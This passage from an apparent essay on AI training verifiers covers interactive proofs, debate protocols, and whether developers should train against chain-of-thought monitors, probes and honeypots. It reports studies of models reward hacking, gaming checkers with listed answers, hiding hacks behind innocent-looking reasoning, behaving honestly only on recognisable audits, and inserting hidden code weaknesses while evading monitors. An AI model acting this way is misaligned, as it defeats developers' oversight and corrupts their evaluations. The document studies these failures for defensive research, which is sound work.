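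Unlike Rubric Dropout, audits change the average reward, so letting the model know the audit rate does no harm. Egashira and colleagues rescued stalled training runs with an occasional perfect check, which suggests that audits may also help training at rates well below these thresholds.

The calculation assumes that a model behaves the same way on audited and unaudited attempts. If it can recognise audits, it can work honestly on those attempts and take shortcuts on the rest. The audits would then find nothing wrong, and the shortcuts would keep their full reward. Fable 5.2 cheated less after a one-line hint, which suggests that some models already adjust their behaviour to such signs. An audited task therefore has to look like the others until the model has finished it.

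Some designers can't keep their rules secret, perhaps because they owe an explanation to the people they judge. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2016) describes a game in which a designer announces a rule for accepting or rejecting people, and each person then decides whether to spend money or effort to change how they appear. The designer knows how much these changes take and chooses the rule with that in mind.

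Suppose the designer wants to accept people whose honest score is at least 5. Acceptance is worth 1 to each candidate, and each point of padding reduces that benefit by 0.25, so nobody will pad by more than four points. If the designer announces a threshold of 5, anyone with an honest score of at least 1 can pass. If the threshold is 9, only those with an honest score of at least 5 will reach it. The designer now accepts the right people even though everyone knows the rule. The disadvantage is that candidates with honest scores between 5 and 9 also have to pad.

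A threshold works only if padding takes effort. A language model can add a favoured word to its answer with almost no effort, as Qwen3-4B did every time Wang and colleagues asked, so no threshold on the number of such words would separate good answers from bad ones. The comparison is inexact because a model in training doesn't weigh effort as an applicant does. The nearest equivalents are the penalty for moving away from the starting model and the difficulty of producing the feature. But a designer who expects the rules to become known should still base them on things that are hard to produce without doing the work, such as correct vowel counts for words that nobody has chosen yet.

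## Verifiers that hold up even when the model knows them

For some tasks a designer can do better than making evasion difficult, and can calculate in advance how likely any cheat is to pass. The method comes from the theory of interactive proofs, which computer scientists have studied since the 1980s. A powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a weaker verifier that a claim is true, and the verifier can ask questions before deciding. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, state the two properties that such a procedure needs:

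- Completeness: if the claim is true, an honest prover gets it accepted with probability at least 1 − γ.
- Soundness: if the claim is false, no prover gets it accepted with probability greater than δ.

"No prover" includes provers that have read the verifier's code or trained against it for a million steps. In the notation used earlier, soundness means that P(V = pass | T = fail) is at most δ for every policy. Training can raise this probability, but never above δ. A false-positive rate measured on a model's current outputs does not bound the rate after further training.

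*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) distinguishes two strengths of the guarantee: statistical soundness, which holds against provers with unlimited computing power, and computational soundness, which holds only against provers that run in a reasonable (polynomial) amount of time. Computational soundness therefore usually depends on some mathematical problem being too hard for the prover to solve.

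### Catching a false claim with random challenges

Suppose a model multiplies two n × n matrices, A and B, and submits the result C. Recomputing the product in the ordinary way takes about n³ scalar multiplications, or a billion if n is 1,000. Freivalds' check, which Zhang and colleagues mention as an example of a randomised test, takes about 3n², or three million. The verifier sets each entry of a vector r to 0 or 1 by a fair coin toss, then compares A(Br) with Cr. If C is correct, the two are always equal.

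Take A with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B with rows (2, 0) and (1, 5). Their product has rows (4, 10) and (10, 20), but the model submits 21 as the last entry. There are four possible vectors:

| r | A(Br) | Cr | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | pass |
| (1, 0) | (4, 10) | (4, 10) | pass |
| (0, 1) | (10, 20) | (10, 21) | fail |
| (1, 1) | (14, 30) | (14, 31) | fail |

The check catches the error half the time, and it catches any other wrong answer at least that often. Let D = AB − C, so that the check passes only if every entry of Dr is zero. If C is wrong, D has a nonzero entry in some row i and column j. With the other coin tosses fixed, changing r_j from 0 to 1 changes entry i of Dr, so that entry can be zero for at most one of the two values. The check therefore misses the error with probability at most 1/2, and 20 independent checks all miss it with probability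 at most 1/2²⁰, which is less than one in a million.

The argument holds however the model produces C, even if the model has a full description of the procedure, as long as the verifier tosses the coins after receiving the answer. If the verifier always used r = (1, 0), the model could put anything in the second column of C and still pass. With fresh coins, a wrong product earns an average reward of less than a millionth, so training barely reinforces it.

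Randomness alone doesn't make a check efficient. Zhang and colleagues also consider an organiser who checks a conference schedule by picking one of its requirements at random. If the schedule breaks only one of 100 requirements, each check has a 1/100 chance of catching the problem. The organiser would need 1,375 random checks to get the chance of missing it below one in a million, so checking all 100 requirements would be better. Freivalds' check is efficient because at least half of all possible challenges detect a single wrong entry in C.

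When a person carries out the checks, adding more of them also makes it more likely that a correct answer is rejected. If the reviewer does each check correctly 99% of the time, a correct answer passes all 20 checks only about 82% of the time. Zhang and colleagues therefore look for a number of checks that keeps both wrong acceptances and wrong rejections acceptably low.

### What a proof checker leaves to people

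Lean checks proofs without random challenges. For the formal statement, δ is zero no matter who wrote the proof, unless there is a bug in Lean's kernel, the small program that checks each step. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, from August 2026, describes an internal model that solved open problems and then translated its arguments into Lean. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* notes that anyone can run the check on a later result about fluids, so nobody has to take the company's word for the mathematics.

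In October 2026 OpenAI published a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which many results about the problems computers can't solve quickly rely on. Its AI found the refutation, which was checked in Lean. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of values to n yes-or-no variables makes every clause in a formula true, where each clause has up to three variables. Trying every assignment takes up to 2ⁿ attempts. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) summarises the hypothesis as the claim that 3-SAT takes exponential time in the worst case. The algorithm OpenAI's model found has a running time whose exponent grows more slowly than n.

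A reader who trusts Lean can trust the derivation without following it, but somebody still has to read the formal statement. *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026) lists what people needed to confirm: that the statement describes ordinary 3-SAT, that it defines machines and running time in the usual way, and that the proof doesn't rely on questionable assumptions. If the formal definition had let a machine try every assignment in one step, a fast running time would have been easy to prove, but the proof would have had no bearing on the hypothesis. Before the refutation, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow had warned in *Respect the P v NP Problem* that computational complexity is "very messy to formulate technically".

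Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, read the Lean statement and found that it correctly expresses the intended result, with a weaker bound than the manuscript's. Popular AI gives the exponents:

- Lean: n × (log log n)² / √(log n), up to a constant
- manuscript: n × (log log n) / √(log n), up to a constant

Both grow more slowly than n, so either refutes the hypothesis, but Lean has not verified the manuscript's sharper bound. Szeider also calculated that the algorithm attaining that bound is an exhaustive search on any input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, and no computer could store a larger input. The proof meets the true standard if the goal is to settle the hypothesis, but the theorem, though correct, doesn't provide a faster program for 3-SAT.

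In training, it therefore matters who writes the statement. If people write it and the model supplies only the proof, the model can't gain by proving something easier. A model that writes both can evade the checker through its choice of statement, as in the translation task where Lean accepted statements that asserted nothing.

### Listing the answers instead of finding the rule

In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) studied a checker that ran without error but tested the wrong thing. It checked answers to the logic puzzles mentioned earlier, each of which describes some trains and their cars and gives each train's direction. The model has to write a short logical rule that explains the directions, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". The checker applies the rule to the same trains and compares the results with the given directions. A model can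 therefore pass by listing the eastbound trains ("train0 is eastbound" and so on), as the trained models did. GPT-5 wrote a disguised version that had the form of a rule but used the names of particular cars as its conditions.

Helff and colleagues expose these lists by checking the same answer again on a logically equivalent puzzle. They rename every train and car but leave colours and other attributes unchanged. A rule about red cars still works, but a list fails because it refers to trains that no longer exist. An answer that passes on the original puzzle and fails on the renamed one is a shortcut. The test needs only the model's final answer, so outsiders can apply it to commercial models whose reasoning they can't see.

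The table shows the results on the 250 hardest puzzles. The last column is the sum of the other two, which is the score the original checker would have reported.

| Model | Passed with a rule | Passed with a shortcut | Original checker's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | under 1% | 50% |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 44% | 24% | 68% |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 23% | 7% | 30% |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 8% | 0% | 8% |
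| GPT-5 nano | 3% | 74% | 77% |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 2% | 3% | 5% |
| OLMo 3 32B | 2% | 0% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 0% | 1% |

The original checker would have ranked GPT-5 nano first, although that model found a rule for only 3% of the puzzles. More than 90% of the shortcuts came in the harder half of the benchmark, which fits the earlier calculation that evasion spreads where honest work rarely earns reward. GPT-5 mini also took more shortcuts when it had more time to think.

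None of the models that Helff and colleagues classify as not trained on automatic verdicts took a shortcut. This at most suggests that such training leads to shortcuts, because the researchers had to assume how OpenAI trained its models, and two of the three OLMo models trained on such verdicts took no shortcuts either. The third, OLMo 3.1, took some, and it had more of this training than OLMo 3.

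Helff and colleagues provide better evidence with a controlled experiment. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model for about 500 steps, one on the original checker and the other on the renamed puzzles. In the first run, scores on the original and renamed puzzles rose together until about step 250. The original puzzle score then kept rising while the renamed puzzle score levelled off, and the gap reached about 3.5 points out of 10. In the second run, the gap stayed near zero.

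Renaming works even if the model expects it, provided the model can't predict the new names. But it only blocks shortcuts that use names, so a model can pass without finding the rule, and the designer has to think of the other shortcuts. For example, a model could describe every eastbound train by its attributes, as in "it has a short red car and three wheels, or a long blue car and a round load", and so on. This list contains no names, so it would pass on both versions. Testing the answer on new trains would catch many such lists.

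Designers can also look for a verifier's weaknesses before training. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) proposes fuzzing the verifier, which means feeding it many unusual or faulty outputs to see which ones it accepts. Fuzzing can find false acceptances, but unlike a soundness proof, it can't show that none remain.

### Training a verifier against a deceptive prover

Essays and most explanations have no formal statement to check, so some researchers have tried to train a verifier that is sound. Anil and colleagues introduced the prover-verifier game in 2021 for yes-or-no questions. In this game, a prover learns to write arguments that convince a verifier, while the verifier learns to accept only correct ones. Kirchner and colleagues applied the idea to school mathematics in 2024. Zhang and colleagues report that people with limited time found the prover's solutions easier to check.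 But the trained prover was right only 60% of the time, compared with 80% for a model trained only to be correct. Kirchner and colleagues called this loss a legibility tax.

Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, avoid the loss of accuracy by training a solver to get the right answer and a separate translator to rewrite its solution so that the verifier can check it. The translator also practises a sneaky role, in which it knows the right answer and must argue convincingly for a wrong one. On a set of school problems, the solver scored 57.0% and the translated solutions scored 56.9%. Kim and Lee's version of the older game scored 22.3%, though they suggest that part of this loss may have come from not letting the prover reason before writing.

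They also prove a theorem about the game's equilibrium when the verifier commits to a strategy first and the translator then gives its best response. At equilibrium, the translator keeps the solver's answers, and the verifier gives full marks to the translator's correct solutions and zero to every possible wrong solution. They prove soundness, meaning that every wrong solution scores zero, by contradiction. If the verifier gave some wrong solution a positive score, the sneaky translator could do better by submitting it, so the game would not be at equilibrium.

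This reasoning assumes that the sneaky translator finds any convincing wrong solution that exists. In the experiment, the translator was a 7-billion-parameter model trained for a limited number of steps, and Kim and Lee report two rounds. The translator took longer to find convincing wrong solutions in the second round, so the verifier had become harder to fool. But the translator still found them, and the theorem doesn't apply to a game that stops before equilibrium. Training the verifier also requires an answer key, which designers don't have for the work they most want to check.

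Researchers sometimes use "soundness" to mean a measured error rate. *Neural Concept Verifier* (2025), for example, bases it on how often one trained adversary fools the verifier. A low rate is useful evidence about that adversary, but a stronger one may fool the verifier more often.

Asking a network more questions doesn't necessarily help either. *Trust but Verify* (2026) calculates that, in the ideal case, a false claim that survives each round of questioning with probability at most q survives T rounds with probability at most q^T. With q = 1/2 and 20 rounds, this is about one in a million, the same as in the matrix check. But the matrix check gets a new chance to catch the error with each new set of coin tosses, while a language model that doesn't understand the subject may miss the same flaw in every round, so the false claim may be about as likely to pass after 20 rounds as after one.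 In the paper's experiments on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions, whether a verifier accepted an answer was almost unrelated to whether the answer was right, apparently because the verifier lacked the necessary knowledge.

Requiring that a learned verifier never accept a wrong argument can greatly increase the number of mistakes made while learning it. *Verify to Amplify* (2026) considers a learner that starts with a finite set of candidate verifiers and sees arguments one at a time. If the learner is allowed both to accept wrong arguments and to reject correct ones, it can follow the majority of the remaining candidates, and each mistake eliminates at least half of them. With 1,000 candidates, it makes at most about 10 mistakes. A learner that must never accept a wrong argument has to reject an argument whenever any remaining candidate rejects it. In the worst case,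 each false rejection eliminates only one candidate, so the learner can make 999 mistakes before it finds the right verifier.

### Debate and the flaw nobody can find

In 2018 Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed having two models argue before a weaker judge. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a large change to a program. One model writes the change, and the other claims that a particular function returns the wrong value. The first model defends the function by citing a library's documentation, and the second replies that the production system uses a different version. The judge only has to look up the version number.

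The original debate theorem shows that a fast judge can reach the right verdict on any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. It assumes that both sides play perfectly, that they have unlimited computing power, and that the debate's length can grow polynomially with the size of the question. Chen and colleagues add that debate needs two models of equal ability with the right incentives, one of which tells the truth. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) objects that a procedure for certifying answers doesn't show that training will teach a model to produce them.

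A single prover can convince a verifier of the same class of claims if the whole computation is available as mathematics. But nobody can write out human judgment this way, so a protocol can only ask people questions and use their answers. Chen and colleagues show that one prover is still enough when changing a small fraction ε of those answers would not change the conclusion. In their most efficient protocol, the number of human answers needed grows in proportion to 1/ε. If the conclusion depends on every answer being right, the verifier may have to check them all. They cite a proof that no single-prover method can cover every such computation.

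Debaters with limited computing power face another difficulty, which Barnes described in 2020 as the obfuscated arguments problem. Let x be the product of two very large primes. A dishonest debater claims that x is prime, divides the possible factors into ten ranges, and claims that each contains no factor. The opponent can run a fast test showing that x is not prime, so both debaters know that at least one of the ten claims is false. But finding the false claim would mean finding a factor of x, which neither can do. The opponent has to guess which range to dispute, and the debate continues inside that range. It almost always ends at a true claim, so the dishonest debater almost always wins.

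In the prover-estimator debate of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the prover divides its claim into subclaims, and its opponent, the estimator, assigns each one a probability of being true. The estimator therefore no longer has to locate the flaw. The prover then chooses a subclaim to pursue and earns reward by correctly predicting whether the estimate is too high or too low. If exactly one of ten subclaims is false and nobody knows which, the estimator can give each a 90% chance of being true. The prover will usually pick a true one, for which the estimate is off by only 10 percentage points, and so earns little.

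A July 2026 revision corrected an error in the main theorem. Under the corrected theorem, an honest prover earns a positive average payoff against any estimator if it can answer every subclaim and its argument is stable. An argument is ρ-stable if changing each subclaim's answer with probability at most ε changes the conclusion with probability at most ρ × ε. The theorem also guarantees that for every prover that often answers wrongly, there is an estimator that keeps the prover's average payoff low, even if the prover's arguments are unstable.

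This guarantee is weaker than soundness as defined above, because it holds on average over many questions and the estimator's strategy depends on the prover's. It also requires a lot of computation when an argument has many parts. The bound on the estimator's computation contains a factor of 2^(3q) for q subclaims per step, which is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a protocol that works on each individual question. Suppose a claim is true if most of the papers in a field are sound and support it, and the prover says that two-thirds of them do. If the claim is false, at most half do, so the prover must have misrepresented at least a sixth of all the papers. An opponent who doesn't know which papers are misrepresented can pick one at random from the supposed two-thirds and will find a misrepresented one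 with probability at least (1/6)/(2/3), or 1/4. If the prover instead says that 50 of 99 papers support the claim, a single error could change the result, so the opponent can object that the argument is too sensitive and win immediately.

The quantity ρ measures this sensitivity, and here it is 4. If each paper's reliability depends on further evidence of the same kind, and the debate goes d levels deep, a single debate catches a false claim with probability at least 1/ρ^d. With three levels, that probability is at least 1/64. Running 878 debates reduces the chance of missing the false claim to below one in a million. Each debate needs at most one human judgment, so this takes at most 878 judgments, whereas checking everything would take 970,299 if there were 99 papers at each level.

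The prime-number trick fails under these rules. A single factor in any range would overturn the conclusion, so ρ equals the number of ranges and the opponent can object. But the rule also rejects correct arguments in which every step has to hold, including ordinary mathematical proofs. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest having debaters prove mathematical subclaims in Lean and using debate for the rest. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol limited to human judgments can do much better than theirs. Any such protocol needs a number of judgments proportional to ρ^d to find a false subclaim reliably.

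### Debate with a fallible judge

These debate theorems all assume that the judge answers the smallest questions correctly. But people and language models make mistakes, and a debater can learn which ones. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) cites an analysis by Voudouris and colleagues in which the judge's systematic errors let dishonest debaters win. Running 878 debates wouldn't help if the judge made the same mistake in each.

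*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tested a simple form of debate in training. A version of Gemini 2.5 Flash acted as both solver and critic, writing solutions to mathematics problems and criticising them. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged each solution eight times. The solver's reward was the share of verdicts in its favour, and the critic received the rest. The researchers used the answer key only to measure accuracy.

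Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, because it had learned to exploit the judge. With a critic, the judge's accuracy held roughly steady for much longer. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7% with the critic, compared with 72.6% without it and 77.3% when the answer key supplied the reward. The runs with a critic had a quarter of the learning rate and used only about half of each batch for writing solutions. This slower training may account for some of the added stability, but it less easily explains the higher peak.

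The critic could exploit the judge too. In early runs, the judge favoured longer critiques, so the critic's grew longer and longer until it won on almost every problem. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead to this outcome unless designers constrain the players. They also describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues in which accuracy rose but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

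Kenton and colleagues solved the problem by limiting critiques to 150 words, which also left the critic less room to explain a complicated error. A judge that met the theorems' assumptions wouldn't need the limit, because no critique, however long, could win against a correct, well-supported solution.

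## Training on a verifier or keeping it for testing

In the debate experiment by Kenton and colleagues, the researchers could tell that the solver was exploiting the judge because they had an answer key that didn't affect the reward. The key was a held-out verifier, meaning one used only for testing. When the key supplied the reward instead, the solver reached its highest accuracy. An answer key can work well for either training or testing because it has few mistakes for a model to exploit. Most verifiers make more mistakes, and a developer who trains on one may get a better model but can no longer rely on that verifier to test it.

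### One test, two uses

*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, a 2026 essay, recounts a numerical example of this choice that Matt MacDermott gave in 2025. A developer has a list of ideas for training an aligned model, meaning one that reliably does what its developers intend, but only 10% of the ideas work. The developer also has a test that passes 90% of aligned models and fails 90% of misaligned ones. This test is the verifier, and it judges a whole model instead of a single attempt, so a false acceptance is a misaligned model that passes.

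Suppose the developer picks ideas at random, trains a model with each, and discards every model that fails the test. Of 1,000 models trained this way, 100 are aligned and 900 are misaligned. The test passes 90 from each group, so a model that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned.

Suppose the developer adds a penalty for failing the test to the training objective. MacDermott assumes that the test is easy to evade, in that every misaligned model that fails has a counterpart with nearly the same parameters that is also misaligned but passes. Training then needs to make only a small change to each of the 810 misaligned models that would have failed. Practically all 1,000 models now pass, but still only about 100 are aligned, so a model that passes has about a 10% chance of being aligned, the same as before the test.

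The 50% follows from the assumptions by Bayes' rule, but MacDermott acknowledges that the 10% is a judgment about which way training will go. The 10% would be too low if the penalty made some of the models aligned.

MacDermott also compares the two uses to different ways of giving a million pounds to someone who speaks French. If you stop strangers in the street and ask them to translate a sentence, the first to succeed probably speaks French. If you put up a poster announcing the sentence and the prize, the first passer-by can look up the translation.

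Discarding models is expensive. Only 18% of the models in the example pass, so the developer has to train between five and six, on average, to get one that does. The chance that a passing model is aligned may also be far below 50%. In a weaker case that MacDermott concedes, only 1% of ideas produce an aligned model, and an aligned model is only twice as likely to pass as a misaligned one. A pass then raises the odds of alignment from 1:99 to 2:99, a chance of about 2%. Keeping the test out of training has doubled the chance of an aligned model, but it is still too low to justify deployment.

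### Tests that miss the same models

A developer can do better with a second test. Suppose the developer has a monitor that reads a model's reasoning and a set of honeypots, and each correctly classifies 90% of aligned models and 90% of misaligned ones. As before, 90 aligned and 90 misaligned models pass the monitor. If the honeypots' mistakes are independent of the monitor's, 81 of those aligned models and 9 of the misaligned ones also pass the honeypots, so 90% of the models that pass both tests are aligned. The developer has to train about 11 models for each one that passes both.

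If the honeypots passed and failed exactly the same models as the monitor, all 180 would pass again and the figure would stay at 50%. The table shows intermediate cases, where the honeypots still pass 90% of the aligned models but share some of the monitor's blind spots.

| Share of the monitor's 90 false acceptances that the honeypots also pass | Share of models passing both tests that are aligned |
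|---|---|
| 10% (independent mistakes) | 90% |
| 30% | 75% |
| 50% | 64% |
| 90% | 50% |

Honeypots that catch 90% of misaligned models overall could belong in any of these rows, so their overall accuracy is little evidence of how much they add to the monitor. To measure that, a developer would need a set of models that are known to be misaligned but that the monitor passes, which is hard to assemble except by training such models on purpose.

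MacDermott suggests that a few independent tests of decent quality could be as good as one very good test. If 1% of trained models are aligned, and aligned models pass each test 90% of the time while misaligned models pass 45% of the time, a model would have to pass seven tests before the chance that it is aligned rose above 50%. The developer would have to train about 118 models, on average, to find one that passes all seven.

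Independence is also hard to get. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) describes a typical setup in which one frontier AI agent monitors another by reviewing its actions and reasoning. Two such monitors are likely to share many blind spots. Tests that use different records, such as a model's reasoning and its behaviour in honeypots, are more likely to make different mistakes.

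### How redesign turns into training

MacDermott's calculation assumes that the developer picks every new idea at random. Real developers look at why a model failed and change their method accordingly. MacDermott grants this, but argues that this is still closer to random search than to gradient descent, which adjusts a model's parameters in many small steps toward a better score. Researchers can overfit to a test they use only for validation, though in practice this has been a much smaller problem than overfitting to training data.

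How small it stays depends on what the changes do. Suppose the developer keeps all 1,000 models and modifies the ones that fail. Each round of changes makes a quarter of the failing models pass the test without affecting whether they are aligned.

| Rounds of changes | Aligned models that pass | Misaligned models that pass | Share of passing models that are aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 90 | 50% |
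| 1 | 93 | 293 | 24% |
| 3 | 96 | 558 | 15% |
| 10 | 99 | 854 | 10% |

After ten rounds, the developer is in about the same position as with the training penalty, although the test never contributed to any model's reward. The example is pessimistic because it assumes that no change makes a model aligned. A developer who understands a failure may well remove its cause, and the figure would then fall more slowly or even rise.

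*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) describes an OpenAI study in which GPT-4o read a more advanced model's reasoning to look for reward hacking. When the monitor exposes a weakness in a training environment, the natural response is to repair the environment. The paper raises the concern that repairing only the weaknesses the monitor can find may push the model toward hacks that the monitor misses. The researchers had seen no evidence of this and described any such pressure as very slight. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Most Forbidden Technique* (2025), takes the stricter view that any use of a monitor's findings that affects any model adds to the pressure, and that the pressure accumulates.

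Ten pass-or-fail verdicts on finished models can reveal at most ten bits about the test, far fewer than the verdicts on every attempt in a training run can. So a developer who redesigns a method a few times in response to such verdicts is probably far from training on the test. A developer who reads every trace that the monitor flags may be closer, because a trace contains far more than one bit.

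Statisticians call a milder version of this problem multiple comparisons. In MacDermott's original example, a misaligned model has a 10% chance of passing, so a developer who trains seven misaligned models has a 52% chance of seeing at least one pass. The Bonferroni correction divides the acceptable error by the number of tries, so to keep the overall chance at 10% or less, the test would have to pass no more than about 1.4% of misaligned models. The essay quotes Beren Millidge, who proposes similar measures. He would scrutinize models more closely the more rounds of fine-tuning they have had, and keep a reserve of tests that developers never train on, ending the project if any of them gave an alarm. The correction works well when misaligned models pass by luck, but not when changes make them better at passing, because the test's error rate then rises above the one used in the calculation.

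Random search also has a weakness, because the ideas on the list may succeed or fail together. Suppose there is a 10% chance that alignment is easy and every idea works, and a 90% chance that none does. If the first model passes the test, it has a 50% chance of being aligned, as before. If the first fails and the second passes, the chance is only 10%, because the failure was evidence that no idea works. After two failures and a pass, it is about 1%. A developer who keeps going until some model passes will eventually get one, but it will be aligned only 10% of the time. Interpreting a pass therefore requires knowing how many models failed before it.

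### Which verifiers to keep out of training

Mowshowitz argues that developers may train on a model's output, but never on the method that produces it or on any technique for inspecting that method. Developers rely on this inspection to discover misbehavior, and training on it would make it useless where they need it most. Mowshowitz expects a model under light training pressure to stop the misconduct that the monitor catches, because that is easier to learn than deception. Under heavier pressure, he expects the model to learn to fool the monitor.

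When Baker and colleagues added the monitor's verdict to the reward, relatively little reinforcement learning produced an agent that was more capable than one trained without the verdict and hacked no more than it did. With more training, the agent wrote innocent-looking reasoning and kept hacking. The researchers recommended that developers not put strong optimisation pressure directly on the reasoning of frontier models.

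John Wentworth, an alignment researcher whose views the essay summarises, thinks the same worry applies to grading a model's output. A person or model that grades answers also rewards bad behaviour that looks good, and the problems that remain are the hardest for developers to notice and fix. The general argument for evasion supports this part of Wentworth's view, since it applies to any verifier. But Wentworth's position rules out most of the ways developers now align models. The alternative is to understand a model's internal concepts well enough to write the desired goal into it directly. Nobody can do this yet, and the essay reports that Wentworth now puts the chance of a good outcome below 50%.

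Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability (the study of models' internal workings) at Google DeepMind, starts from the same observation but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, he argues that all training optimizes a proxy for what developers want. If that is acceptable for a model's outputs, he sees no reason in principle to rule it out for its internals, and he thinks researchers have to find out by experiment which proxies are safe.

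Much of Nanda's discussion concerns probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activations and estimate, for example, whether the model is lying. If developers train a model on a fixed probe's verdicts, the model may learn to evade that probe, but they can probably train a new one afterwards and use it for testing. If they retrain the probe every hundred steps, they put pressure on the model to become unreadable to probes in general. A commenter objected that a model which had shifted its representations in a way that a new probe could follow would probably keep shifting them in that way. Nanda replied that repeated retraining puts much more pressure on readability and would eventually destroy it. Nanda presents the distinction between fixed and retrained probes as an intuition that needs testing.

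Bronson Schoen replied that the important thing is to have a held-out detector. A model's internal processing produces its reasoning, which influences its behaviour. Developers who train on behaviour can still check the reasoning and the internals for warning signs. If they train on the internals and the warning signs disappear, the model may have learned to hide them, and there is no earlier step to inspect. Schoen also thinks developers have the burden of proof backwards, because they assume a useful technique causes no obfuscation until somebody shows that it does.

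Nanda answered that "held-out detector" covers many different tools. Training on a simple linear probe might leave more complicated probes working, and training on a probe for one concept might leave probes for other concepts intact. Nanda also doubts that much would be lost, since no existing lie detector seems trustworthy enough to serve as an important test. Schoen needs at least one verifier whose mistakes are independent of the training verifier's, and Nanda wants experiments that would show which verifiers those are. They differ mainly over what developers should do before the results are known.

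Many people would reserve a model's written reasoning for testing. Pachocki and colleagues call monitorability a core pillar of OpenAI's safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe, and say the company has so far relied partly on chains of thought for monitorability. Refusing to train on the reasoning protects it from one threat, but a developer who reserved nothing else would be depending on a test that is likely to weaken anyway as models improve.

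Steven Byrnes is concerned with a much longer period, in which a model keeps learning after its initial training and developers try to maintain its good character with regular corrections. If the judge that applies the corrections is a copy of the model, it drifts along with the model. If the judge is fixed, strong optimisation will eventually find inputs that fool it. Weak optimisation is less likely to fool the judge, but Byrnes thinks the model will in time drift too far for gentle corrections to bring it back. The penalty for moving away from the starting model presents the same dilemma. The essay's reply is that drift and correction might settle into a stable cycle, particularly with several different judges. Neither side offers an experiment long enough to test this.

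Byrnes leaves some room for training on internals, suggesting that human brains do something similar without ruining their own beliefs. On this account, people learn beliefs only from errors in predicting what they will see and hear. An innate reward depends on those beliefs but changes only people's desires, so it can't make the beliefs more flattering. An AI system built this way would have to keep the parameters for beliefs separate from those for desires, which Byrnes considers very hard.

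### When it pays to train on a test

*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* favours training on some verifiers, provided that they are strong and diverse, and keeping others for testing. In the earlier example, suppose that the monitor and the honeypots make independent mistakes, and that the developer trains on the monitor, which flags 810 of the 900 misaligned models. Whether this training is worthwhile depends on how many of the 810 it repairs and how many it only teaches to evade the monitor.

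| Use of the two tests | Share of passing models that are aligned | Models trained for each pass |
|---|---|---|
| Reserve both | 90% | 11 |
| Train on the monitor, which repairs none of the 810; reserve the honeypots | 50% | 5 to 6 |
| Train on the monitor, which repairs 400 of the 810; reserve the honeypots | 90% | 2 |
| Train on both, which repairs none | 10% | 1 |

If training repairs about half of the models that the monitor flags, the developer gets the same assurance as from two reserved tests and trains two models instead of 11. If it repairs more than half, training on the monitor gives more assurance and still requires training fewer models. This assumes that the honeypots catch models that have learned to evade the monitor as often as they catch the others. If those models also evade the honeypots, neither test will catch them.

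The essay calls for better estimates of this split between hidden misalignment and real improvement. The most direct evidence it cites is a 2025 experiment by the research group FAR. The researchers trained models on paired truthful and deceptive answers, where a lie earned approval if a detector reading the model's activations missed it. They knew which answers were lies, so they could check what the models had learned.

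| Conditions | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Detector catches fewer than about 70% of lies; model trains on its own new attempts | Model evades the detector and lies more than 85% of the time |
| Detector catches more than about 80% of lies | Model lies less than 25% of the time |
| Strong penalty for moving away from an honest starting model | Model lies less than 25% of the time |
| Training on a fixed set of answer pairs | Model lies less than 25% of the time |

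An AI model supplied these details for the essay's author, so the exact thresholds call for some caution, but the effects of detector quality and of the penalty match the earlier formula. A model that learns from a fixed set of answers has fewer chances to find the detector's blind spots, because it doesn't make new attempts and learn which ones succeed. The essay describes the models in the last three rows as genuinely honest, which seems generous when they may still have lied in up to a quarter of cases.

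In another FAR experiment, researchers trained models with a penalty from deception probes on programming tasks, where the models learned to hard-code the answers to the tests. Some models changed their internal representations so that the probes no longer responded, and others wrote justifications for the shortcut. When the probe penalty was large enough and training kept the models close enough to the starting model, the models solved the problems honestly. Both experiments suggest that training on a detector can work under the right conditions, but a developer needs a trusted measure of honesty to know whether those conditions hold.

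The case for diverse verifiers rests partly on an experiment in which Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 3.7 to insert hidden weaknesses into code without alerting a monitor. When the penalty came from only one monitor, the model learned to use its reasoning to evade that monitor, whether it read only the finished code or the reasoning as well. When the penalty came from both monitors, the model could no longer use reasoning to improve its success rate without alerting the one that read the reasoning. The two monitors' blind spots evidently overlapped too little for this model to exploit. Sonnet 3.7 is an old model, and a more capable one might find an overlap that it missed.

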